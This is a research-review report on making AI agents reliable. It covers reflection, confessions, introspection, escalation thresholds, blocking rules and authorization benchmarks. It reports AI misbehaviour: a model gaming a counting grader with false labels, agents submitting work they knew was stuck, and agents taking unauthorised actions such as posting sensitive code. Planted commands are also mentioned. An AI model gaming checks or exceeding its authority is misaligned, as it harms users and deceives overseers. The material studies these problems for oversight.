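An engineering report by Anthropic describes a system in which one Claude agent built web applications and another tested them. Before each stage, the two agreed on what the finished work should do. The tester then used the application in a browser, as a person would, and checked its database. If the work fell below a threshold on any criterion, the stage failed and the builder received a list of faults. One stage of a game-making application had 27 criteria for its level editor alone.

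When a single agent built the same application, the result looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to the player's input. The full system's version was playable, though it still had faults and cost over 20 times as much. This was only one comparison. The full system also included a planning agent that had expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, so the tester may account for only part of the improvement.

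In early runs, the tester was lenient even though it had access to evidence. It found real faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. The engineer still found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

The tester's value also depended on the model. It caught important faults throughout Claude Opus 4.5's work. Opus 4.6 could build many of the same parts reliably on its own, so for those the tester only added cost, though it still helped with the hardest parts. This is expected from the arithmetic of review, because a higher $a$ leaves fewer errors to repair.

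### Reflection only when the agent is in doubt

If a review spoils some right answers, it would help to review only the doubtful ones. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, built a harness that uses the agent's stated doubts to decide when to reflect. It requires no training. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and explains any doubts.
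2. If $c$ is at or above a threshold, by default 0.85, the harness carries out the action.
3. If $c$ is below the threshold, the harness shows the agent its own explanation and asks it to address those concerns. It does this three times in parallel, and each attempt can go through up to three rounds of revision.
4. The harness scores each proposed action by adding the confidence of the attempts that chose it and dividing by three. It selects the action with the highest score.
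5. If confidence is still too low and the agent could see only its last five steps, the harness restores the full history and repeats the reflection.
6. The harness stores the chosen action with its confidence and explanation, so that later steps can take the doubt into account.

Suppose the agent chooses to open the fridge in two of the attempts, with confidence of 0.9 and 0.7, and to search a drawer in the third, with confidence of 0.95. The fridge scores $(0.9+0.7)/3 = 0.53$ and the drawer $0.95/3 = 0.32$, so the agent opens the fridge, because two attempts that agree can outweigh a single more confident one.

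The table shows the share of tasks completed on ALFWorld and on WebShop, the simulated online shop, with 140 tasks in each.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Agent checks every action before taking it | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Reflexion, after two failed attempts | 67.9% | 30.7% |
| Majority vote among six proposed actions at each step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
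| Doubts stored, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when in doubt, doubts not stored | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Forcing the agent to check every action helped a little, and having it reflect only when in doubt helped more. But much of the gain may come from making several attempts and choosing among them. Majority voting, which involves no reflection, achieved more than half of the full method's improvement on both benchmarks. The full method beat voting by about seven tasks on ALFWorld and eight on WebShop.

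Zhang and colleagues also compared the outcomes on ALFWorld task by task. The full method succeeded on 20 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, and failed five that the ordinary agent had completed. The repair rate was therefore 0.39 (20 of 51 failures) and the spoiling rate was 0.06 (5 of 89 successes). If these rates held for other agents, the method would help any agent that completed fewer than about 87% of its tasks. They probably wouldn't hold exactly, because a better agent's failures are likely to be harder to repair.

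In one of the spoiled runs, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold, so it had to reflect. Its reflection raised the possibility that the object was a pencil. The agent then went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

Reflection changed the agent's confidence far more reliably than it changed the agent's results. At every threshold tested, confidence rose after more than 90% of reflections, and it often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. In the worst cases, which Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation", an agent starts out unsure, reflects, invents a plausible reason to continue, and becomes confident in a plan that fails. A supervisor who saw only the final confidence would miss the agent's initial doubt, which was a useful warning.

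The method was also less selective than its design suggests. In a separate comparison of thresholds with the full history available, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the agent's success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 87.1% to 92.1%, but also increased the share of steps it reflected on from 35% to 77%. At 0.95, it reflected on 83% of steps and its success rate fell to 90.0%.

The benefit was smaller when Zhang and colleagues added the method to a research agent that plans web searches and writes reports. With Gemini 2.5 Pro both writing and judging the reports, the average quality score rose from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100.

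### Training an agent to know when to think

Zhang and colleagues rely on a model's existing ability to express doubt. KnowSelf, the method that Qiao and colleagues propose, trains a model to recognise the steps at which it needs help. They started with recorded solutions, in which the correct action at every step was known, and asked the untrained model for its next action at each step. The model's response determined the training example:

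- If the first action was right, the example contained only that action.
- If the first action was wrong but the model corrected it when told to rethink, the example contained the mistake, a marker for reflection, the model's second thoughts and the right action.
- If the model was wrong both times, the example contained a marker for knowledge, a relevant rule from a small collection and the right action.

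In one task, the agent had to put a clean egg in the microwave. It found an egg in the fridge but rejected it because it wasn't clean, and after reflecting, it decided to look elsewhere for a clean one. More reflection of this kind wouldn't have helped, because the agent was missing the rule that it should first find an object and then clean it.

After further training to prefer right actions to its own wrong ones, the model produced the markers itself while it worked. On ALFWorld, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 84.3%, compared with 75.4% to 78.4% for three other training methods. It used the collection of rules for 15% of its actions, while two of the other methods supplied knowledge at every action. On WebShop, the model scored 67.1, compared with 63.9 for the best alternative.

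KnowSelf reduces unnecessary reviews by teaching the model where it tends to go wrong. The model learns this from known right answers, so KnowSelf is poor evidence of what an agent could discover by examining itself. Qiao and colleagues also tested KnowSelf in only two simulated environments, with small models from 2024.

More recently, *Agent-Reflex* (2026) trained a model to recover from errors, using examples of recovery shown to work. The trained model scored 17.5% on VitaBench, a benchmark of long tasks with tools, compared with 6.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model that used Reflexion. The training may have improved other skills too, so the difference doesn't measure the value of reflection alone.

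*LoongReflect* (2026) argues that a model rewarded directly for reflecting may learn to do it often and superficially without completing more tasks. It instead proposes using a teacher model that is given the outcomes of different branches of a run, which again supplies information that the agent didn't have at the time.

### Confessions

A review that fails to improve the work can still be useful if it tells the user what went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

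A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty, and its score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this should favour honesty. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it does better by cheating. Afterwards, it can usually show how it cheated. If the grader accepts this evidence more than 50% of the time, and a dishonest confession would succeed only 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average.

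One experiment tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length, and the grader accepted these labels as correct. The same grader judged the model's confessions, but these became more accurate as training continued, until they reported almost every failure.

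Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions should therefore work better against overclaims, where the agent's record contains the truth, than against false beliefs. For example, an agent that thought its message had reached Alex Turner would not have known there was an error to confess.

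The main answer can remain misleading, so a user would also have to ask for the confession and act on it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list but never mention a problem nobody asked about. In some of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. The tests covered single answers, so it isn't known how accurately a model would confess after hundreds of steps, when part of the record might no longer be in its context.

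### Introspective awareness

A model that reviews its own answer might have an advantage over an outside reviewer. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can draw on the same internal activations that produced its answer, including information it never wrote down. They had not yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate.

Experiments at Anthropic show that models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a comparison text to get a pattern representing capitals. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or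 shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer of the network and the best strength. Other models did worse. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and even in successful trials, the model may have invented the rest of its description. In a 2026 follow-up with open models, Macar and Yang also found modest detection rates, with no false alarms. Models that had only been pretrained lacked the ability, which appeared during later training.

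Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-review. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently judged whether the word was its own partly by checking its earlier internal state.

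This ability could help a model reject text that someone else inserted into its reply, but it might not help with a sincere mistake. The activations behind a false belief would match the words that expressed it, so the model would correctly conclude that it had meant what it wrote. Experiments that plant errors in a model's reply, including Tsui's, could overstate how well the model corrects itself, because a capable model may sometimes recognise that a planted error isn't its own.

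## Experiments that make agents ask, defer or pass a check

Unlike self-review, autonomy restrictions take some decisions away from the agent. They may make errors less likely, help people detect them sooner, or limit the harm they do. In trials, agents did much better with help from a person, but they were poor at judging when to ask and what to ask about. Checks that software enforces before an action don't depend on that judgement, but they stopped only some errors and often blocked correct actions.

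### When asking is worth the cost

Asking takes up a person's time, so it makes sense only when an error is likely or expensive enough. Suppose that asking costs $c_a$, a wrong action costs $c_w$, and a right action costs nothing. An agent with probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$ if it acts. Acting is cheaper than asking only if

$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_a, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_w}$$

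If an error is four times as bad as asking, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that states 80% confidence will act. If it is right only 60% of the time, acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for asking.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold does as well for a calibrated agent, and that a constant bias in the agent's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. An agent that overstates its chances by 20 points will act whenever its true chance exceeds 55%. Many of the coding agents described earlier overstate their chances by more than that. A developer who knows the size of the bias can correct for it, in this case by requiring a stated confidence of 95%. But no threshold helps if the agent is equally confident in its good and bad decisions.

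The rule also assumes that the person is always right and that asking is always equally burdensome. If the person makes the same harmful error with probability $q$, the threshold falls by $q$. With a person who is wrong 10% of the time, the agent should therefore act above 65%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that most research on such rules assumes a person of fixed reliability, although people's performance changes with factors such as fatigue. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the burden of asking varies too, because experts can handle only so many questions. The best threshold may therefore change during the day.

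In a long task, the agent must also decide when to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a stopping problem. If the agent waits, it may learn whether it needs help, but it may also take an irreversible action first. Help is therefore most useful before the agent commits to an action. In the Alex Turner run, that would have been before it renamed the account.

### How models weigh the costs

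DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight AI models make this choice. The models predicted what people would do, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each question included a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The AI model then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision to a person.

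All the models handed over fewer decisions as the hint became more accurate, but they differed greatly in how accurate it had to be before they acted. The table shows the accuracy at which each model would act half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it acts half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
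| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

These figures come from a straight line fitted to each model's choices. A value over 100% means the line predicts that the model would hand over most decisions even if the hint were always right. The prompt didn't state any costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a developer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent without changing its instructions. Caution didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model was less cautious.

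A model's caution also had little to do with its estimate of its own accuracy. When given no hint, Mixtral 8x7B acted more often than any other model, which suggests it had the highest estimate, yet it was among the most reluctant to act when given a hint.

The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating. With these penalties, the rule recommends answering if the hint is more than 75% accurate and escalating if it is less accurate. The table shows how often each model followed the rule.

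| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it was both given the cost and allowed to reason about it. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also led the model to hand over fewer decisions, so it acted too often.

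Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model made the right choice in almost every test, including every test on film recommendations, which the worked examples did not cover.

When the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The score is an average over six cost ratios, so it understates how much the invented figure can matter. A figure of 80% usually leads to the right choice when an error costs twice as much as asking (a threshold of 50%) or fifty times as much (a threshold of 98%). But at a ratio of four, where the threshold is close to the invented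 figures, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training had taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate its own chance of being right. An agent on a long task rarely gets that estimate from anyone else. Escalation can lower the chance of error in the decisions the agent hands over, but not in those it wrongly keeps.

### Noticing that information is missing

An agent may also need help because its instructions are incomplete. It can then ask for clarification, requesting only the missing fact and making the decision itself. Asking before it acts makes an error less likely, but only if the agent notices that something is missing.

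*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when information is missing or unclear. The researchers removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. One query asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

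| Model | Queries, all facts given | Queries, agent must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

An agent that finds three of four gaps still fails the test, but the agents also missed many individual gaps. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the queries and 35% of those in the software tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex found 14% and 24%.

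The GPT models usually went ahead on a false assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed but did nothing about it. In 45% of its failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Being better at recognizing uncertainty wouldn't have helped in those cases unless something also made the agent act on it.

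Making an agent ask all its questions at the start would not solve the problem. Claude found 61% of the gaps in a query task when it could see the database, but 11% when it could see only the task description. Most of the gaps became apparent only once it had begun to work.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 32B with rewards for asking about information that was actually missing and small penalties for irrelevant or repeated questions. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about when to ask.

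### Asking about what matters

Newer models still ask for clarification too rarely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an October study of agents that operate computers, counted how often they asked on information-finding tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

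In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured in November whether agents ask about the facts that matter. The agents planned deliveries, staff rotas and similar operations from incomplete records, and could question an operator who knew the missing facts. Software calculated which of those facts would change the best plan. In one task, the best routes changed if the first vehicle had to return by 10:00, but not if the second had to return by 10:40. An agent that asked many questions without targeting the facts that matter would learn both kinds equally often.

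The agents were only slightly more likely to learn the facts that mattered than similar facts that made no difference. Before submitting a plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the first kind and 32% to 41% of the second. These ranges exclude GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

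The resulting plans were often impossible to carry out, including 58% of GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans and 98% of GLM-5.3 Flash's. When the researchers supplied all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model.

The operator could also reject a plan, and the agent then had up to two more attempts. This lowered the share of unworkable plans to 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 58% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Rejection reveals errors sooner and can expose gaps that the agent didn't ask about, but it doesn't prevent the initial error. It is safe only if the operator checks the plan before anyone carries it out.

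People may also give agents less help than the simulated operators used in tests. When 19 volunteers played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact the agent needed to correct the plan, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues therefore built a simulated operator that imitates the volunteers' habits, and used it for the results above.

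### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

A single confidence score doesn't show why an agent's confidence is low. The task may be difficult, or the user may have asked for a shirt without giving a colour or size. Asking the user a question would help only with the missing details. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report at every step both their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If the incompleteness score was 0.5 or more, the agent had to ask for clarification.

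Matsnev tested this on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the requests lacked a detail, such as the object to move or the place to put it. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full one. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, attempted 100 tasks in each setting. The table gives averages across the models, calculated from the published results. F1 combines the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were warranted.

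| Method | Shopping, F1 | Shopping, right decision to ask or not | Household, F1 | Household, right decision to ask or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Two separate scores | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |

Separating the scores clearly helped, but the results are still modest. Half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of about 0.67. The new method barely matched that on household tasks and did worse on shopping tasks, where only about half its decisions were right.

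The single score did worse than chance on shopping tasks. The published rates imply that DeepSeek asked questions about 31 of the 50 complete requests and only five of the 50 incomplete ones. A complete request lists more details for a product to match, so the agent may have had more to doubt. With separate scores, DeepSeek asked questions about 35 of the incomplete requests, but also about 29 of the complete ones.

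No single threshold suited every model. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on household tasks, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88. A developer would have to set the threshold separately for each model, as with the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested.

The extra reporting may also distract agents from the task. Across all five benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6% when agents reported one score to 27.0% when they reported two. This 1.6-point difference could be due to chance, even with about 2,500 runs for each method. Matsnev also found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and very little on what to do.

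### Calling an expert after repeated failures

A simpler rule is to call for help after repeated failures, regardless of the agent's confidence. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this in Minecraft. The agent broke each task into parts, and a part counted as failed if the agent didn't finish it within a set number of steps. When the number of consecutive failures exceeded a limit, normally three, the harness called a human expert.

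Ten people who knew the game took turns as the expert. In one version, they read the agent's log and wrote advice that went straight to the agent. In another, a separate language model questioned them and worked their answers into a plan. The table shows the results with the larger of the two models used for this.

| Method | Medium tasks completed | Expert's time per task | Hard tasks completed | Expert's time per task |
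|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 64% | none | 10% | none |
| Expert reads the log and advises | 86% | 81 seconds | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Model questions the expert and writes a plan | 96% | 33 seconds | 82% | 79 seconds |

The agent often failed because it didn't know something about the game, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe. Without that knowledge, trying again or restoring the agent to an earlier state would probably lead to the same failure. The expert supplied the missing fact, much as the reminders did in Serval's counting experiment.

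The researchers then tested different failure limits on two tasks. For a wooden sword, the agent succeeded every time with any limit up to five failures. For a stone pickaxe, which takes more steps, success dropped sharply once the limit went above three. Raising the limit from one to three on the pickaxe task cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Further increases saved little, because the expert's time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds. Three was therefore a good limit for this task, but the right limit depends on how much the agent can hurt its own chances while it keeps trying.

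This rule limits how long the agent can stay stuck before someone finds out, but it doesn't make a first error less likely. The agent doesn't need any self-knowledge for the rule to work, but the harness must be able to detect the failure. A similar counter could have interrupted the agent waiting for Alex Turner if the harness had treated waiting without progress as failure. But an agent that wrongly believes it has finished would never trigger such a counter.

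### Rules that block an action

Some errors produce no visible failure. In the simulated airline of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent can cancel a ticket in violation of the airline's policy, and the booking system will accept the command. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on these airline tasks left the database wrong without any error message.

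They added four gates, small programs that check an action against the database before it takes effect. The gates covered cancellations, baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hadn't read. If an action broke a rule, the gate blocked it and returned the reason, so the agent could try something else.

The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points.

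Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. Developers therefore need to test each rule separately, since a good average can hide a rule that mostly blocks correct actions.

A gate blocks a forbidden action after the agent chooses it but before it does harm. The agent learns of the problem at once, so errors are detected sooner, but it must still find the right action. On tasks where at least one gate blocked an action, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of those runs still failed.

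*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) also found that limits can increase success. An agent with restricted actions, detailed error messages and required confirmations completed 23 of 25 office tasks and did nothing unsafe. Without these limits, it completed 17 and produced two unsafe outcomes. But the trial was small, and the restricted agent needed a person to step in on eight tasks.

### Where to enforce a rule

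Blocking an action until a check has passed is safer than trying to guide the agent through the steps before it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared two ways of requiring verification before an agent changed any records. One divided the work into phases and limited what the agent could do in each, which gave a violation rate of 4.4%. The other blocked any change until verification had succeeded, and there were no violations. The block also raised task success to 49%, compared with 20% for the phased design, probably because the agent was otherwise free to choose its own steps.

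Advice also depends on the agent following it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested software that recorded which steps an agent had finished and which it was allowed to take. When the software only told the agent not to take a step, Qwen3.6-35B followed the instruction 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro every time. When the software blocked the step instead, 93% to 98% of runs in the main comparison succeeded, regardless of how capable the model was.

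Blocking relies on the software's record, which can be wrong. When the researchers corrupted the record at random, an average of about 0.8 errors per run cut success from 98% to 72%, and about 1.9 errors cut it to 41%. If the record wrongly showed a step as done, the agent could neither correct the error nor go back and do the step.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a trade-off in which such checks refuse some valid actions to prevent wrong ones. An agent can usually recover when a valid action is refused, but perhaps not when a wrong action goes unnoticed. The check the paper proposes determines only whether an action is valid and unambiguous as written, not whether the intended change is right.

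Such checks can't catch many of the errors that agents make. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, and Claude estimated that rules enforced during the run could have caught the problem in 30 of them, while an independent judge that read the evidence the agent had ignored could have caught it in 70. A judge might still have missed the problem in some of those 70 runs, because the estimate only counts runs where it would have had something to find.

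### Three levels of checking in a radiology department

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) tested both kinds of check together in a simulated hospital record system with invented patients. Agents had to record whether someone had communicated a finding, draft notes for a meeting about cancer patients, or update the status of a recommended follow-up. Of the 48 cases, 43 had a second version that added a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

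Six models attempted every version under three levels of restriction, for a total of 1,638 runs:

- With permissions only, agents could act through a fixed set of tools, and the system rejected badly formed entries and mixed-up patients.
- With fixed rules, the system also applied 11 checks, for example that a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination.
- With a checker, a language model, Gemma-4-31B, also compared each proposed entry with the patient's documents.

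An agent could revise a blocked action up to twice. Another program then compared the final record with an answer key that three radiologists had agreed on. An error counted as high-severity if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient. The table gives averages across the six models.

| Measure | Permissions only | Plus fixed rules | Plus rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a high-severity error (95% confidence interval) | 19.4% (12.7–26.2) | 16.7% (11.0–22.3) | 13.2% (8.0–18.4) |
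| Without misleading statements | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| With misleading statements | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Actions blocked | none | 196 | 595 |
| Blocked actions that were correct | none | 125 (64%) | 404 (68%) |

Together, the rules and the checker prevented about a third of the high-severity errors, lowering the error rate by 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). Each case appeared at all three levels, so the researchers could compare results on the same cases. Adding the checker to the rules lowered the error rate by 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). The effect of the rules alone, a reduction of 2.8 points, is less certain because its interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5. None of the effects was clear for individual models, so the evidence for the safeguards comes from the results combined across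 models, which the researchers describe as exploratory.

One case shows how a block can help. A scan had revealed an unexpected blood clot in a patient's lung, and there was no record that anyone had told the referring doctor. The previous day's X-ray report, also in the file, recorded that someone had phoned through a different finding. In its summary of the scan, GLM-5.3 tried to list the X-ray finding as communicated. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry, asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot, and finished correctly. With permissions only, the same model left out that request, a high-severity error.

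Of the 170 runs in which the system rightly blocked something, 41 still ended with a high-severity error. Some agents removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

The checks protect patients by keeping some errors out of the record, but they don't improve the agent's judgement about its sources. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not the run ended in a high-severity error. In the cases with misleading statements, 58% of the seriously wrong entries cited that document as their source. Most of the agents had evidently read the false statement and believed it. A rule can confirm that a letter exists and concerns the right patient, but not that its writer named the correct side of the body.

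Eminovic and colleagues tested whether a more capable checker would recognise such statements by replacing Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. With Claude, the error rate was 2.1 points higher (interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher). Claude blocked 135 actions and Gemma blocked 240, and about the same share of those blocks were justified (28% and 32%). The test showed no sign of a benefit, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors look well supported by the documents, so a more capable checker may be no more likely to reject them.

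The unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce task success, because the agents could revise their work and try again. They would matter more if a person had to review each block, since there were 404 false alarms in 546 runs. The cases were synthetic, and the researchers caution that the error rates don't apply to real hospitals.

Of the high-severity errors, 55% arose when the agent reported that the task was complete, often without having sent a query it should have sent. The rest arose when it wrote the entry, and none arose while it was only reading. Eminovic and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating checks on these two steps, flagging statements that conflict with another source, and having a person confirm the work before the agent closes a task.

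## Whether written limits and human approval hold in use

Many of the limits people set for agents are only sentences in a prompt, such as "check with me before deleting anything", and they work only if the agent follows them. Human approval depends on the person noticing what is wrong with a request. In tests from 2026, agents often did things their users hadn't authorised, and human supervisors approved many of the actions they should have stopped.

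### Agents that exceed their instructions

Someone who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete has not asked it to delete any. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in October how often agents keep to such limits when only the wording of the request enforces them. They built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, by turning 44 documented cases of real agents overstepping into 286 tasks in ten settings, including travel, finance and healthcare.

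Each task specifies the user's request, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions that the request doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account. In one run, the agent exceeded its authority by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

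The agent could technically take the unauthorised actions in the test environment, but no task required them. It could also contact a simulated user at any time. This user refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, but never mentioned the limit unprompted.

Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The models overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The table shows the rate for each model.

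| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so success doesn't show that an agent stayed within its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overstepping varied by harness, from about 14% of runs in two of them to 18.9% in the third.

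Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That conclusion is too strong, because they modelled the tasks on past failures and built some pressure to overstep into each. Ordinary requests probably produce a lower rate. But the judge checked only for the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so it would have missed others. The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they can't show how an agent behaves hours after receiving its instructions.

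The researchers sorted the pressures into 14 kinds. Twelve are ordinary features of work, such as a vague request, an instruction that no longer applies, a quicker route than the permitted one, or a colleague without authority who makes the action sound reasonable. In the other two, someone acts maliciously, either by planting a command in a document the agent will read or by forging an approval.

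In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues don't give separate rates for the 14 kinds of pressure, so it isn't clear which ordinary pressures mattered most. The gap may arise because developers train models to resist planted commands, while a vague request contains nothing obvious to resist.

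Higher stakes didn't reliably make agents more careful. In another 91 pairs, the unauthorised action caused direct harm, such as a loss of money or private data, in one version and none in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with the harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

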